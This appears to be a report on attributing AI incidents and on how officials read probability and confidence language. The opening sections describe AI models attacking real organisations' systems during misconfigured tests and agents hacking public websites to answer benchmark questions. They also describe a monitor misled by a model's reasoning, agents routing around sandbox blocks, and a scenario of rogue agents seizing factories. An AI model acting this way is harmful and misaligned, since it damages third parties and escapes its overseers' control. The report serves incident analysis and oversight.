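Of the other two models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The other, an internal research model, stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real. Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign in July. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original decision to stop may have been luck.

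Anthropic's July search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Biased reasoning can also mislead the tools that look for misbehaviour. According to noze, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50 per cent when it saw only the actions and their results. An incident team that gives an analysis tool a suspect agent's reasoning should therefore also run the tool without that reasoning.

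### A fault and an AI's conduct can both be causes

After its second diagnosis, Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. But a more careful model with the same open connection could have left real organisations alone, so the incidents required both the misconfiguration and the model's conduct.

Anthropic has some evidence for this from simulated versions of the tests. In a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models would do so roughly 30 per cent of the time. The fault was the same for all three, so it cannot explain the difference. The newer models' output always correctly described the exercise as a simulation, so the figures may not apply to real systems.

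AISI's incident supports the same conclusion. In this case, the internet connection was deliberate, and the faulty prompts do not fully explain what happened, because in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed.

The usual ACH matrix treats explanations as mutually exclusive, so it works badly when a fault and an autonomous agent both contributed to an incident. A team that found an open internet connection might count it as evidence for a fault and therefore against autonomous AI, even though the connection gave the agent its opportunity. The team should record the open connection separately, as it would a bad permission or a sandbox flaw.

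An official considering a halt needs to know about both the fault and the model's conduct. Closing the connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and an official told only about the fault might reasonably have done nothing more. But Mythos 5 was running elsewhere, and its conduct was a reason to check those systems too. If the official had heard only about Mythos 5's conduct, they might have restricted it and left the same connection open for the next model.

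Anthropic's revision is more credible because it made the company look worse. But the company investigated its own model, and much of the evidence depends on tests it designed. It has agreed to give METR access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

### A campaign that people directed

An attack's degree of automation reveals little about who is behind it. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a human operator assigned the work to groups of Claude Code agents. Anthropic, as quoted by The Blaze, still described the campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

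Much like Hugging Face in July, a victim of this campaign would have seen an agent working quickly through a network, with no obvious person behind it. The difference was in the instructions, which Anthropic could see but the victims could not.

Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese-sponsored. Identifying a sponsor takes different evidence from showing that a person gave the orders. Instructions to spy on a list of targets can show that someone directed the agents without showing which government, if any, that person worked for. Under the US rules on likelihood and confidence, "high confidence" does not express how likely a judgment is to be true, though most readers will take it to mean that Anthropic was nearly certain.

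Investigators can sometimes learn about the person directing an attack without the AI company's help. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes a campaign of about seven weeks in which a single operator used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets. The security company Gambit disclosed the campaign after recovering the attacker's own materials. A team that finds a suspicious machine early in an incident should preserve it, since it may hold the only available evidence of who was giving instructions.

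### Attribution from public traces

In September, volunteers began identifying agents from traces the agents had left on public websites. The volunteers had no access to any company's logs, so they relied on the agents' targets, methods and timing. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described thousands of agents "believed to be OpenAI's" that had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a test. OpenAI later confirmed the volunteers' provisional attribution.

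In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used that confirmed case to assess others. They found three attempts to hack public data sources and linked two of them to the agents on the wiki. They also found apparent agent activity from as early as November 2025, but marked the evidence from before March 2026 as weaker. Grading each finding separately lets readers accept the better-supported ones without accepting the rest.

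A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers described more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. They reported that more than 10,000 contained a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all of the tagged requests matched a question in a benchmark published by Google. The tag suggests a link to OpenAI, but anyone could have added it. The benchmark indicates what the agents were probably trying to do, but not who was running them, because any developer can use it.

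The same researchers were more cautious about attributing 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen were crude hacking attempts. The methods and dates were close to those of agents already attributed to OpenAI, but the researchers wrote that they did "not confidently attribute" the attempts to the company. Their caution was sensible because agents from different developers might well use the same trick to get past the same obstacle.

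Missing records limit this kind of investigation. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours using only public data to study agents that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations. Some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive information. An official who heard that a search of public data had found no theft would need to know that these records were missing.

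Transluce lists both the model and its operator as unknown in some of the October reports. One of these concerns an attempt to answer a question about a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. The question came from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark for AI models. Two automated workflows used public web services to analyse the recording, and one spread its code across 42 web addresses.

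A fault is unlikely, because a malfunctioning program would not split into 42 useful parts. An AI agent probably did it, since the workflow was answering a question written to test AI models. But the operator might have told the agent to work this way, or the agent might have found the route itself because its sandbox blocked the ordinary one. The public traces fit both explanations. The company that hosts the model could search its logs for the 42 addresses, but investigators do not know which company to ask.

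## Experiments on how readers understand likelihood and confidence

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 per cent, which startled the chairman, whose staff had assumed a much lower figure. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

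The disagreement inside the board perhaps troubled Kent even more than the policy staff's misreading, because the members had worked on the text together and thought they agreed. An incident team could easily make the same mistake. If three responders sign a note saying there is a "serious possibility" that an agent acted on its own, one may mean 20 per cent and another 80, but the official who reads it will assume they agree.

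In the same 1964 issue of the CIA's journal, Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a wider survey. It covered 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts gave a percentage for each of 41 expressions, and the policy officers did so for a shorter list. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 per cent of people answered within ten points of the most common figure. Only 16 of the 41 passed. These are some that might appear in an incident report:

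| Expression | Most common reading (analysts / policy officers) | Share within ten points of it (analysts / policy officers) |
|---|---|---|
| almost certainly | 90% / 90% | 99% / 94% |
| probably | 75% / 70% | 90% / 86% |
| unlikely | 20% / 20% | 80% / 79% |
| we believe | 70% / 70% | 55% / 54% |
| possibly | 50% / 50% | 53% / 51% |
| indicates that | 70% / not asked | 51% / not asked |
| serious possibility | 60% / 70% | 49% / 55% |

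Only about half of the analysts agreed on what probability "indicates that" expresses. "The logs indicate that an agent deleted the database" sounds like a plain report of a finding, and an engineer who writes it may not realise that it expresses a probability.

Most people in the survey agreed that "unlikely" means a chance of about 20 per cent, which is the very bottom of the 20 to 45 per cent band that ICD 203 now gives it. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) cites a review of many such surveys that put the usual reading at 16 per cent. If analysts think there is a 40 per cent chance that autonomous AI caused an incident, they can correctly call it "unlikely" under ICD 203, but an official who reads the word in the ordinary way will think the chance is about 20 per cent or less.

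### The Defense Intelligence Agency tries percentages

*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes the best-known attempt to replace such words. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began adding to selected reports a percentage for the probability of a judgment and a letter from A to C for confidence in the sources. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, had repeatedly complained about phrases such as "it is believed". General Samuel Wilson, who became head of DIA that year, thought that analysts could give percentages if weather forecasters could.

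At the end of the trial, DIA asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages and said these increased their trust in the agency's judgments. They had little enthusiasm for the letters. In July, DIA extended the percentages to every major judgment in one of its main series of reports and dropped the letters. It kept using the percentages until at least August 1977, and probably for another two years in some form.

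Marchio found no definitive explanation for why the percentages disappeared, but both of their main supporters had left by autumn 1977. In a study published in April 1977, researchers interviewed 97 people who wrote or read intelligence, and none mentioned the percentages as an example to follow. A DIA analyst from the period recalled that some colleagues had too little training and that the agency did not consistently check how often its judgments proved right.

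The trial is weak evidence about understanding. Five out of six readers did not reply, and those who did reported what they liked, which may differ from what they understood. Their increased trust could even be a bad sign, since some of the analysts worried that percentages would make a hunch look more precise than it was. The readers' lack of enthusiasm for the letters is easier to interpret. They could tell from a bare "C" that the sources were poor, but not what was wrong with them or whether better ones were coming.

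### How much readings vary, and whether a table helps

More recent experiments suggest that a word such as "likely" may not have a stable meaning even for one reader. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Participants gave a best estimate of what "likely" and "unlikely" meant, as well as the lowest and highest values each word could cover, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the others gave inconsistent answers. For example, someone might say that "likely" means 70 per cent and later that it means between 75 and 90 per cent.

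Intelligence agencies have mostly tried to solve this with tables of definitions. In *Words or numbers?*, Dhami and Mandel (2021) write that virtually all the agencies that adopted rules for expressing probability after the Iraq war chose a set of words tied to numerical ranges, as ICD 203 does. They argue that plain numbers would avoid many of the remaining problems.

Giving readers a table that converts likelihood words into probabilities seems to help only a little. The best-known tests, by Budescu and colleagues, used the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) summarises them in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. People's interpretations often did not match the scale, and the table reduced the mismatch only slightly. People also read words for high probabilities as too low and words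 for low probabilities as too high. If that happens in an incident, an official told that a second blackout is "very likely" will be less alarmed than the analysts intended.

One remedy is to base the table on how readers already understand its terms. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, worked out what people took each term to mean and set its numerical range where their answers agreed most. People understood the resulting tables better than those of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence. This is a good argument for revising the official scales, but it is of little use to a team writing to an official at short notice, because the official may already know the existing scales.

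### Putting the number beside the word

Printing the range next to the word is much easier. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested this online with 924 people, using the ICD 203 scale. Some saw the range in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could click to open the full table or hover over the word to see its range, and a final group saw only the words. The researchers then measured how much each person's interpretation of a term overlapped with its official range.

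The average overlap was 66 per cent with brackets and 32 per cent with words alone. The table and the hovering made no substantial difference, presumably because readers have to decide to use them, and few doubt that they know what "likely" means.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected to the scoring because a reader who took "likely (55–80%)" to mean 60 to 70 per cent lost marks for covering only part of the range, even though that answer is consistent with it. When they rescored the data without this penalty, agreement rose for every format, but was still highest when the range appeared in brackets after the word. In another experiment they describe, 1,202 people used NATO's scale, and readers agreed with the standard significantly more when they saw ranges, with or without words, than when they saw only words.

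Ranges are less useful than single figures when an official needs to combine probabilities. For example, a 60 per cent chance that an agent is responsible and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that halting it would stop the damage give a 30 per cent chance that the halt would work. In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel, Tran and colleagues found that people did such calculations more accurately with single figures than with words, partly because they calculated instead of guessing. They did no better with ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" than with words. Adding the standard range in brackets after a word corrects misreadings of the word, but an official also needs the analysts' own figure for calculations.

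### Advice hidden in the wording

Words for probability can also imply a recommendation. "It is unlikely that an agent did this" and "there is some chance that an agent did this" could both describe a probability of 25 per cent, but the first sounds like a reason to leave the agents running and the second like a reason to stop them. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey the implied recommendation more clearly than the probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. Analysts can therefore accidentally influence whether the agents are stopped, even when they are supposed to leave that decision to the official.

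The same experiments suggest that analysts can't rely on numbers to protect their reputation. Collins and Mandel found that numbers made forecasters look more credible than words did, as earlier research had suggested, but only when a low-probability forecast turned out wrong. Words did better when a low-probability forecast turned out right, and the format made no difference for high-probability forecasts.

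### Do readers confuse confidence with likelihood?

A confidence level should affect the width of the range a reader has in mind, but not its midpoint. For example, "likely" with high confidence might mean 65 to 70 per cent, while "likely" with low confidence might mean 50 to 85 per cent.

Irwin and Mandel found that changing the stated confidence shifted the middle of the range people estimated more than it changed the range's width, for intelligence analysts as well as everyone else. Readers therefore tend to take "likely, with low confidence" to mean "less likely".

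A reader who lowers a probability because it is labelled "low confidence" discounts the weak evidence a second time, since the analysts have already allowed for it. Suppose the analysts would have put the probability of autonomous AI at 80 per cent if they trusted the server's logs, but settled on 60 because an intruder could have altered them. If an official would order a halt at 50 per cent, but lowers the 60 to 45 on hearing "low confidence", the label has prevented the halt.

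The National Intelligence University study that ODNI released cites comments from senior readers who were similarly confused by real reports on the Ukraine crisis in 2014. ICD 203 now requires analysts to state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, which is sensible, but none of these experiments tested whether this removes the confusion.

### What professionals do when the basis is weak

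Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment at the US National War College comes closest to testing how officials use information about likelihood and confidence. Participants were less willing to approve an action when the analysts disagreed or thought further work could change their estimate.

Participants also wanted more information in these cases. Friedman and Zeckhauser asked whether leaders should "gather more information before making a choice", so the experiment can't separate support for investigating from support for waiting. In an incident, an official can investigate without waiting to act, for example by halting some systems while the investigation continues.

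Even when the analysts largely agreed and did not expect further work to change their estimate substantially, average support for gathering more information stayed just above the neutral point of the seven-point scale. An official may therefore want to wait for another set of logs even after the analysts have explained that the logs are unlikely to help.

The kind of action seems to matter too. Average support was 4.9 for the hostage rescue, 4.2 for the drone strike and 2.7 for restricting air travel. A halt is more like the travel restrictions than a raid, because it disrupts many people who had no part in the threat. But the scenarios differed in many ways, and Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against using them to predict how much support a real decision would get.

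The scenarios used short statements about the evidence, the disagreement and the prospects for learning more, without the words "low confidence". These statements gave participants considerably more information than the label would have. If the label also makes readers lower their probability estimates, as Irwin and Mandel's results suggest, it could discourage action more than the statements did. This is an inference from two separate experiments, and nobody appears to have tested it on officials.

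Doing nothing was the default in all three scenarios, so caution about weak evidence favoured inaction, although delay was risky in the hostage case because the rebels might move their captives. During an AI incident, weak evidence might lead one cautious official to leave the systems running and another to stop them until the cause is clearer.

### Do numbers make leaders rash?

A common objection to percentages is that they look more scientific than they are. A leader who hears "65 per cent" might assume the evidence is solid and act too readily. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this by giving people decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid. Half the participants read probabilities in words and half read the equivalent numbers, with "65 per cent" in place of "likely". The table shows how numbers changed support for the proposed action on a seven-point scale.

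| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials at the National War College | All three | −0.10 (could be chance) |
| 199 officials at Air University | Hostage rescue only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people online | All three | −0.45 |

Stating the odds as numbers instead of words made people more willing to wait for information. At Air University, average support for waiting rose from 3.14 with words to 4.11 with numbers. Numbers did not make any of the groups more eager to act. Support for acting fell most when the odds were middling, so numbers did not exaggerate reactions by making good odds look better and bad odds look worse.

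The results for officials are less uniform than the overall conclusion suggests. At the National War College, support fell clearly only in the hostage scenario with middling odds, where it dropped by 0.92. The Air University group received the same scenario, and its results agree, but there is little sign that numbers affected officials' support for the drone strike or the aid.

Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers made people more cautious. Participants may have thought harder about the risks or simply disliked acting on a number. "Likely" may also sound like encouragement in a way that "65 per cent" does not, which would fit Collins and Mandel's findings. More caution is not always better. If an agent is damaging a hospital's systems, an official who waits for another report could do more harm than one who acts on a rough estimate.

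Both versions of the hostage scenario also included a warning that the analysts' judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a percentage is safe when it comes with such a warning, but much weaker evidence about a bare "65 per cent" in a text message.

Using numbers can make the estimates themselves less accurate. In a second experiment, officials and online participants judged the chances that various statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or seven set terms. Friedman and colleagues scored them by squaring the gap between each estimate and the truth, so a lower score is better. Officials who used percentages scored 14 per cent worse than those who used the set terms, mainly because they gave more extreme answers.

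Extreme answers can worsen a person's average score. Suppose seven out of ten statements are true. Someone who gives each a 70 per cent chance of being true scores 0.21 on average, while someone who gives each 90 per cent scores 0.25, which is worse. The second person does better on the seven true statements, but loses more than that gain on the three false ones.

The size of the gap depends on how one converts words into numbers. It fell to 6 per cent with a conversion based on how people usually read the terms. There was no significant difference among the more accurate half of participants, so the problem may largely disappear with skill or effort. Brief training may also help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training reduced overconfidence.

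The objection about false precision is therefore more convincing as a warning to analysts than as a prediction about leaders. An engineer who has never estimated probabilities may well write "95 per cent" when the evidence supports 75, and an official cannot easily spot the error. Separate estimates from several people give some protection, because a lone extreme figure stands out.

### How far the participants resemble officials in an emergency

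The 407 officials in the two 2017 samples were mostly US military officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel. A quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies, and 13 per cent were foreign officers. More than 95 per cent of those invited took part, so the results do not come only from people who were eager to participate. But these officials brief senior leaders or carry out their decisions, whereas a minister, a state governor or the head of a power company may have no training in reading intelligence.

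For such readers, the online experiments may be nearly as relevant as the military ones. In Friedman and colleagues' work, officials and the public generally responded similarly to numbers, and in Irwin and Mandel's, analysts shared the public's confusion about confidence. The participants closest to real decision-makers are still the 63 policy officers who answered Wark's questions in the 1960s, and they only interpreted phrases.

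Everyone in these surveys read at their own pace about situations that could not hurt anyone. An official considering a halt may hear the attribution once, over the phone, when both the official and the caller are tired. Windschitl and Krizan's raffle experiments suggest that haste and non-numerical scales both encourage people to compare an explanation only with its strongest rival. Numbers might therefore help more in an emergency than they did in these surveys. But a hurried official might also remember the percentage and forget the warning that came with it.

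## Past low-confidence judgments given to leaders, and crisis exercises

The answers in those experiments had no real consequences. But presidents and ministers have also received weakly supported judgments when lives or relations with another country were at stake, and four such cases are now partly public.

### The origin of COVID-19

US intelligence agencies have disagreed for years about where COVID-19 came from. The question resembles attributing an AI incident because there are a few rival explanations, the earliest records are missing, and the Chinese government, which may hold the best evidence, has not shared it.

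In 2021, ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* reported that every agency found both an infected animal and a laboratory incident plausible as explanations. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged, with low confidence, that the first infection "was most likely caused by natural exposure to an animal". They gave weight to Chinese officials' apparent ignorance of the virus before the outbreak and to the many ways animals could have passed it on. One agency judged, with moderate confidence, that a laboratory incident was most likely, and gave weight to the inherent risk of coronavirus research. Analysts at three other agencies could not agree on either explanation.

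The risk of coronavirus research is closer to a base rate than to evidence about this outbreak, because the research was equally risky whether or not the virus escaped from a laboratory. If that was the agency's main argument, "moderate" confidence is hard to justify. The summary was better on what could change the agencies' minds, listing information about where the earliest patients caught the virus and proof that a Wuhan laboratory had handled the virus or a close relative before the outbreak.

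The table shows how the positions changed. The 2023 figures come from ProPublica. The 2025 figures come from a National Intelligence Council memo that U.S. Right to Know, a nonprofit newsroom and research group, sued to obtain and described in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*.

| | Favoured a natural origin | Favoured a laboratory origin |
|---|---|---|
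| 2021 | Four agencies and the Council (low confidence) | One agency (moderate) |
| 2023 | Four agencies and the Council | FBI (moderate), Energy Department (low) |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the Council | FBI, Energy Department, CIA (low) |

Counting agencies and looking for the highest known confidence level are both unsound ways to weigh such judgments. In 2023, the first would have led a president to favour a natural origin for COVID-19, and the second might have led the president to favour a laboratory. The agencies had read much of the same material, so agreement among five of them is much weaker evidence than five independent findings. ICD 203 does not define the confidence levels, so the FBI's "moderate" may have reflected different criteria from the other agencies' "low".

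For years, the CIA had declined to judge whether COVID-19 came from a lab or had a natural origin. According to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*, CIA director William Burns asked for a clear determination in the last weeks of the Biden administration. On 25 January 2025, under a new director, the agency announced that a "research-related origin" was "more likely than a natural origin". It stated its low confidence in the same sentence and added in the next that both explanations remained plausible.

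CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reports that the CIA had no new intelligence and had reanalysed what it already held. The Council's memo describes the change as a decision by the CIA "to more precisely define its position". Burns had a good reason to ask, since under ICD 203 analysts should not avoid hard judgments. But anyone who heard only that the CIA had changed its view would naturally assume it had found new intelligence. If an incident team moves from "we can't tell" to "probably the agent" because an official insisted on an answer, it should say so.

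The CIA also broke the rule against stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, and it did not say how much more likely a laboratory origin was. If there are only two possible explanations, "more likely" could mean any probability from just over 50 to 99 per cent.

When people simplified these judgments, some understated them and others overstated them. Washington Examiner's *Intelligence community releases spy agency's 'case' for Wuhan lab leak COVID-19 hypothesis* quotes Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, as saying that the 2021 summary could have been shortened to "we don't know". Science Feedback's *Did CIA conclude SARS-CoV-2 came from Chinese lab* criticises a January 2025 *Daily Mail* headline which stated that the CIA now said Covid "DID come from Chinese lab". Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, fairly described the CIA's conclusion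 as the "most plausible explanation", but added that the most important thing now was to make China pay.

Official statements later dropped the confidence level too. The Trump White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". A press release in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) calls research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology "widely viewed" as the source of a laboratory leak that started the pandemic, although in the last known count more agencies favoured a natural origin. Readers in Irwin and Mandel's experiments tended to treat "low confidence" as a sign that something was less likely, but readers of these statements were not shown a confidence level at all.

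The origin of COVID-19 is still unknown. CBS News reports that scientists consider a natural origin most likely, and intelligence officials say the question may never be settled without China's help. The public can't fully check the agencies' reasoning. According to the 2025 memo, two agencies changed some of their confidence levels because of new reporting, but ODNI blacked out the agencies' names and the reasons. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reports that a retired CIA officer who had helped review the intelligence was still disputing that secrecy in November 2026.

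### Russian bounties in Afghanistan

In June 2020 *The New York Times* reported that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had offered militants money to kill American and allied soldiers in Afghanistan. According to Meduza's *The Insider reveals new details of Russian intelligence scheme* (2025), the evidence included statements from Afghan businessmen arrested as suspected go-betweens. American officials had reportedly also intercepted records of transfers from a GRU-controlled account to one linked to the Taliban.

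Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, criticized President Trump for not acting on the reports of Russian bounties. Once in office, he asked the intelligence agencies to review them. In April 2021, a senior official said the agencies had "low to moderate confidence" that Russian officers had "sought to encourage Taliban attacks against U.S. and coalition personnel in Afghanistan", including with money (Talking Points Memo, *White House Stops Short Of Sanctioning Russia Over Inconclusive Russian Bounties Intel*). The official said the agencies had this level of confidence because the judgment relied partly on what detainees had said and because Afghanistan was a difficult place to collect intelligence.

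The statement gave no likelihood, so readers had to infer one from the confidence level. The news outlet Task & Purpose did so in *Russian bounties on US troops are probably BS*. Its headline attributes that view to the Biden administration, which had not said the bounties were probably false.

The phrase "sought to encourage" also needed careful reading. The Dispatch (2021) pointed out that it describes what Russian officers tried to do, and that the agencies could not say whether the payments had led to any attack. The Dispatch also asked why the Taliban, who had been attacking American forces for most of two decades, would need to be paid to do so. This affects how useful an attack is as diagnostic evidence of a bounty. If the chance of a Taliban attack in a given month were 90 per cent without a bounty and 95 per cent with one, an attack would be only about 1.06 times as probable with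 a bounty, and therefore almost useless as evidence that Russia had paid for it.

In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, April 15, 2021* (2021), a reporter asked Psaki whether Biden regretted his attacks on Trump, and she did not answer directly. She also said that the agencies had high confidence in a related judgment, that the GRU had managed contacts with people in Afghan criminal networks. She called this "consistent with" the alleged encouragement. But the GRU could have had many reasons for such contacts, and a listener could easily have thought that the high confidence also applied to the bounties.

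The same mistake is possible in an AI incident. An analyst who tells an official with "high confidence" that an agent broke into a system has to make clear that this confidence does not cover whether anyone told the agent to do it.

The government matched its actions to the evidence better than one would guess from the public argument. Biden had raised the reports with President Putin in January 2021, before the White House announced the agencies' judgment. Military commanders did not change how they protected their troops. The United States imposed sanctions on Russia on the day of Psaki's briefing, but The Independent reports that they were for election interference, cyber intrusions and other matters, not for the bounties. Asking Putin about the reports does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so it requires less evidence than imposing sanctions.

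Defence officials quoted in Goulburn Post's *Doubts on Taliban bounties on US troops* said that their own intelligence agencies had not corroborated the reports of bounties, and that they did not believe any bounty had led to an American death. The Insider, an investigative news outlet, later published what it describes as new evidence that the GRU paid the Taliban tens of millions of dollars to attack American, coalition and Afghan forces. Meduza reports that The Insider's sources include four former Afghan officials, three of whom held senior posts in Afghanistan's intelligence service. Their accounts make the payments more probable, but may not be independent of the original reports, because the same service could have been a source for both.

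### High confidence on poor evidence

By contrast, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes expressed too much confidence. It stated under the heading "High Confidence" that "Iraq possesses proscribed chemical and biological weapons and missiles", so few officials who read it would have asked for more evidence.

The evidence was poor. UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, so much of the solid information was old. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from one defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence handled him, and American analysts had not questioned him themselves. Analysts also assumed that Iraq was hiding its weapons, so a failure to find them could be explained as successful concealment and counted for little against the judgment.

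In the estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and considered the evidence inadequate, but the main judgment did not change. Congress authorised the use of force the same month, and the United States invaded in March 2003. Investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and in 2005 a presidential commission concluded the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about those weapons. Curveball later admitted he had made up his story.

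The estimate may not have caused the war, since the Bush administration had other reasons for war and had begun preparing before the agencies wrote the estimate. But it shows that readers can't use a confidence level to check the analysts' judgment, because the same analysts choose both. An official who hears that investigators have high confidence that an AI agent acted alone should ask how many independent sources they have and what finding would have changed their minds.

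### The odds before the Abbottabad raid

By spring 2011 the CIA had followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and suspected that Osama bin Laden lived there. The evidence was circumstantial. The residents burned their rubbish and had no telephone or internet connection, and a tall man walked in the courtyard but never left the compound. Nobody had a photograph of his face or a recording of his voice.

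President Obama's advisers disagreed about how likely it was that bin Laden was in the compound. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, which Friedman and Zeckhauser wrote partly in response to this episode, gives the lowest estimates as 30 or 40 per cent and the highest as 95. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, gave 60 per cent. He told Obama that the analysts had the same information but different experience. Those who had spent recent years successfully tracking terrorists were surer than those who, like Morell, had lived through the mistaken judgment that Iraq had banned weapons. He thought the circumstantial case for those weapons had been stronger than the case that bin Laden was in the compound.

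Obama said that the chance was about fifty-fifty and that the decision was "a flip of the coin". He later complained that the percentages had disguised the uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information. His frustration is understandable, but fifty-fifty was not a good summary. Four of the reported estimates, 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent, average 69 per cent. Treating the disagreement as an even chance also ignored the advisers' agreement that this was by far the best lead in years.

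The difference between 50 and 69 per cent may not have affected Obama's decision to act. He approved the raid while treating the odds as even, so he would presumably have approved it at 69 per cent too. The disagreement mattered more to the choice between a raid and an air strike. A raid was riskier for the Americans, but it was better suited to a doubtful target because soldiers could check whether bin Laden was there, whereas a bomb might have destroyed the evidence.

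American forces killed bin Laden in the compound on 2 May, but this one result does little to show whose estimate was best. If either 95 or 40 per cent was the right estimate, and the two had seemed equally credible beforehand, his presence would make it about 70 per cent likely that 95 was right (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40)). There would still be about a 30 per cent chance that the most confident analyst had been far too sure.

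These cases became public because leaders, journalists or Congress argued about them. A low-confidence judgment that an official understood correctly and that led to a sensible precaution would rarely make the news. The four cases therefore show several ways confusion can arise, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. There is no published count of low-confidence judgments to compare them with.

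### An attack without a culprit

Exercises avoid part of this problem, because the organisers choose the situation and watch every participant. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" scenario, Smith and colleagues deliberately did not tell participants who was responsible. The four exercises had 11 to 14 participants each, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

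Each exercise lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were happening abroad. Participants advised the President on who might be responsible, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. The options included military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories, for reasons nobody knew.

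The four groups thought that an attack by China would be an act of war, while responding to a rogue agent would require China's help. A terrorist attack would have called for a broad international coalition, ideally including China. If the President had moved forces towards Taiwan in the first week to deter China, asking for its cooperation in the second week would have been very hard.

Not knowing whether more attacks were coming inclined participants in RAND's scenario towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive steps, even disruptive ones. In the War College experiment, by contrast, officials who heard that the evidence might soon improve wanted to gather more of it first. One likely reason is that waiting seemed more dangerous in RAND's scenario, where people had already died. An official considering a halt could therefore respond to the same "low confidence" by acting or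 by waiting for more evidence, depending on whether the harm seems to be over.

All four groups of participants doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown, and they did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how disconnecting them would affect the public. Even if they had correctly attributed the incident in the first hour, they would have had no workable way to stop the machines. Some measures they favoured whatever the cause, such as stronger defences around critical infrastructure, would also take too long in an emergency unless they were prepared in advance.

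The finding that attribution shaped the response is believable, but the design encouraged it. The organisers asked participants who was responsible, and RAND analysts then picked out the most important issues from notes of the discussion. They also adjusted the scenario slightly between exercises. A more serious problem for studying low-confidence judgments is that participants went straight from no attribution to a confirmed one. Nobody had to decide how to act on a report that an agent was probably responsible but the evidence was weak, which is the situation officials are most likely to face. Smith and colleagues suggest that future groups might be able to attribute the attack quickly. Giving some groups a provisional judgment and correcting it in the second turn would be at least as useful.

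### Exercises about a loss of control

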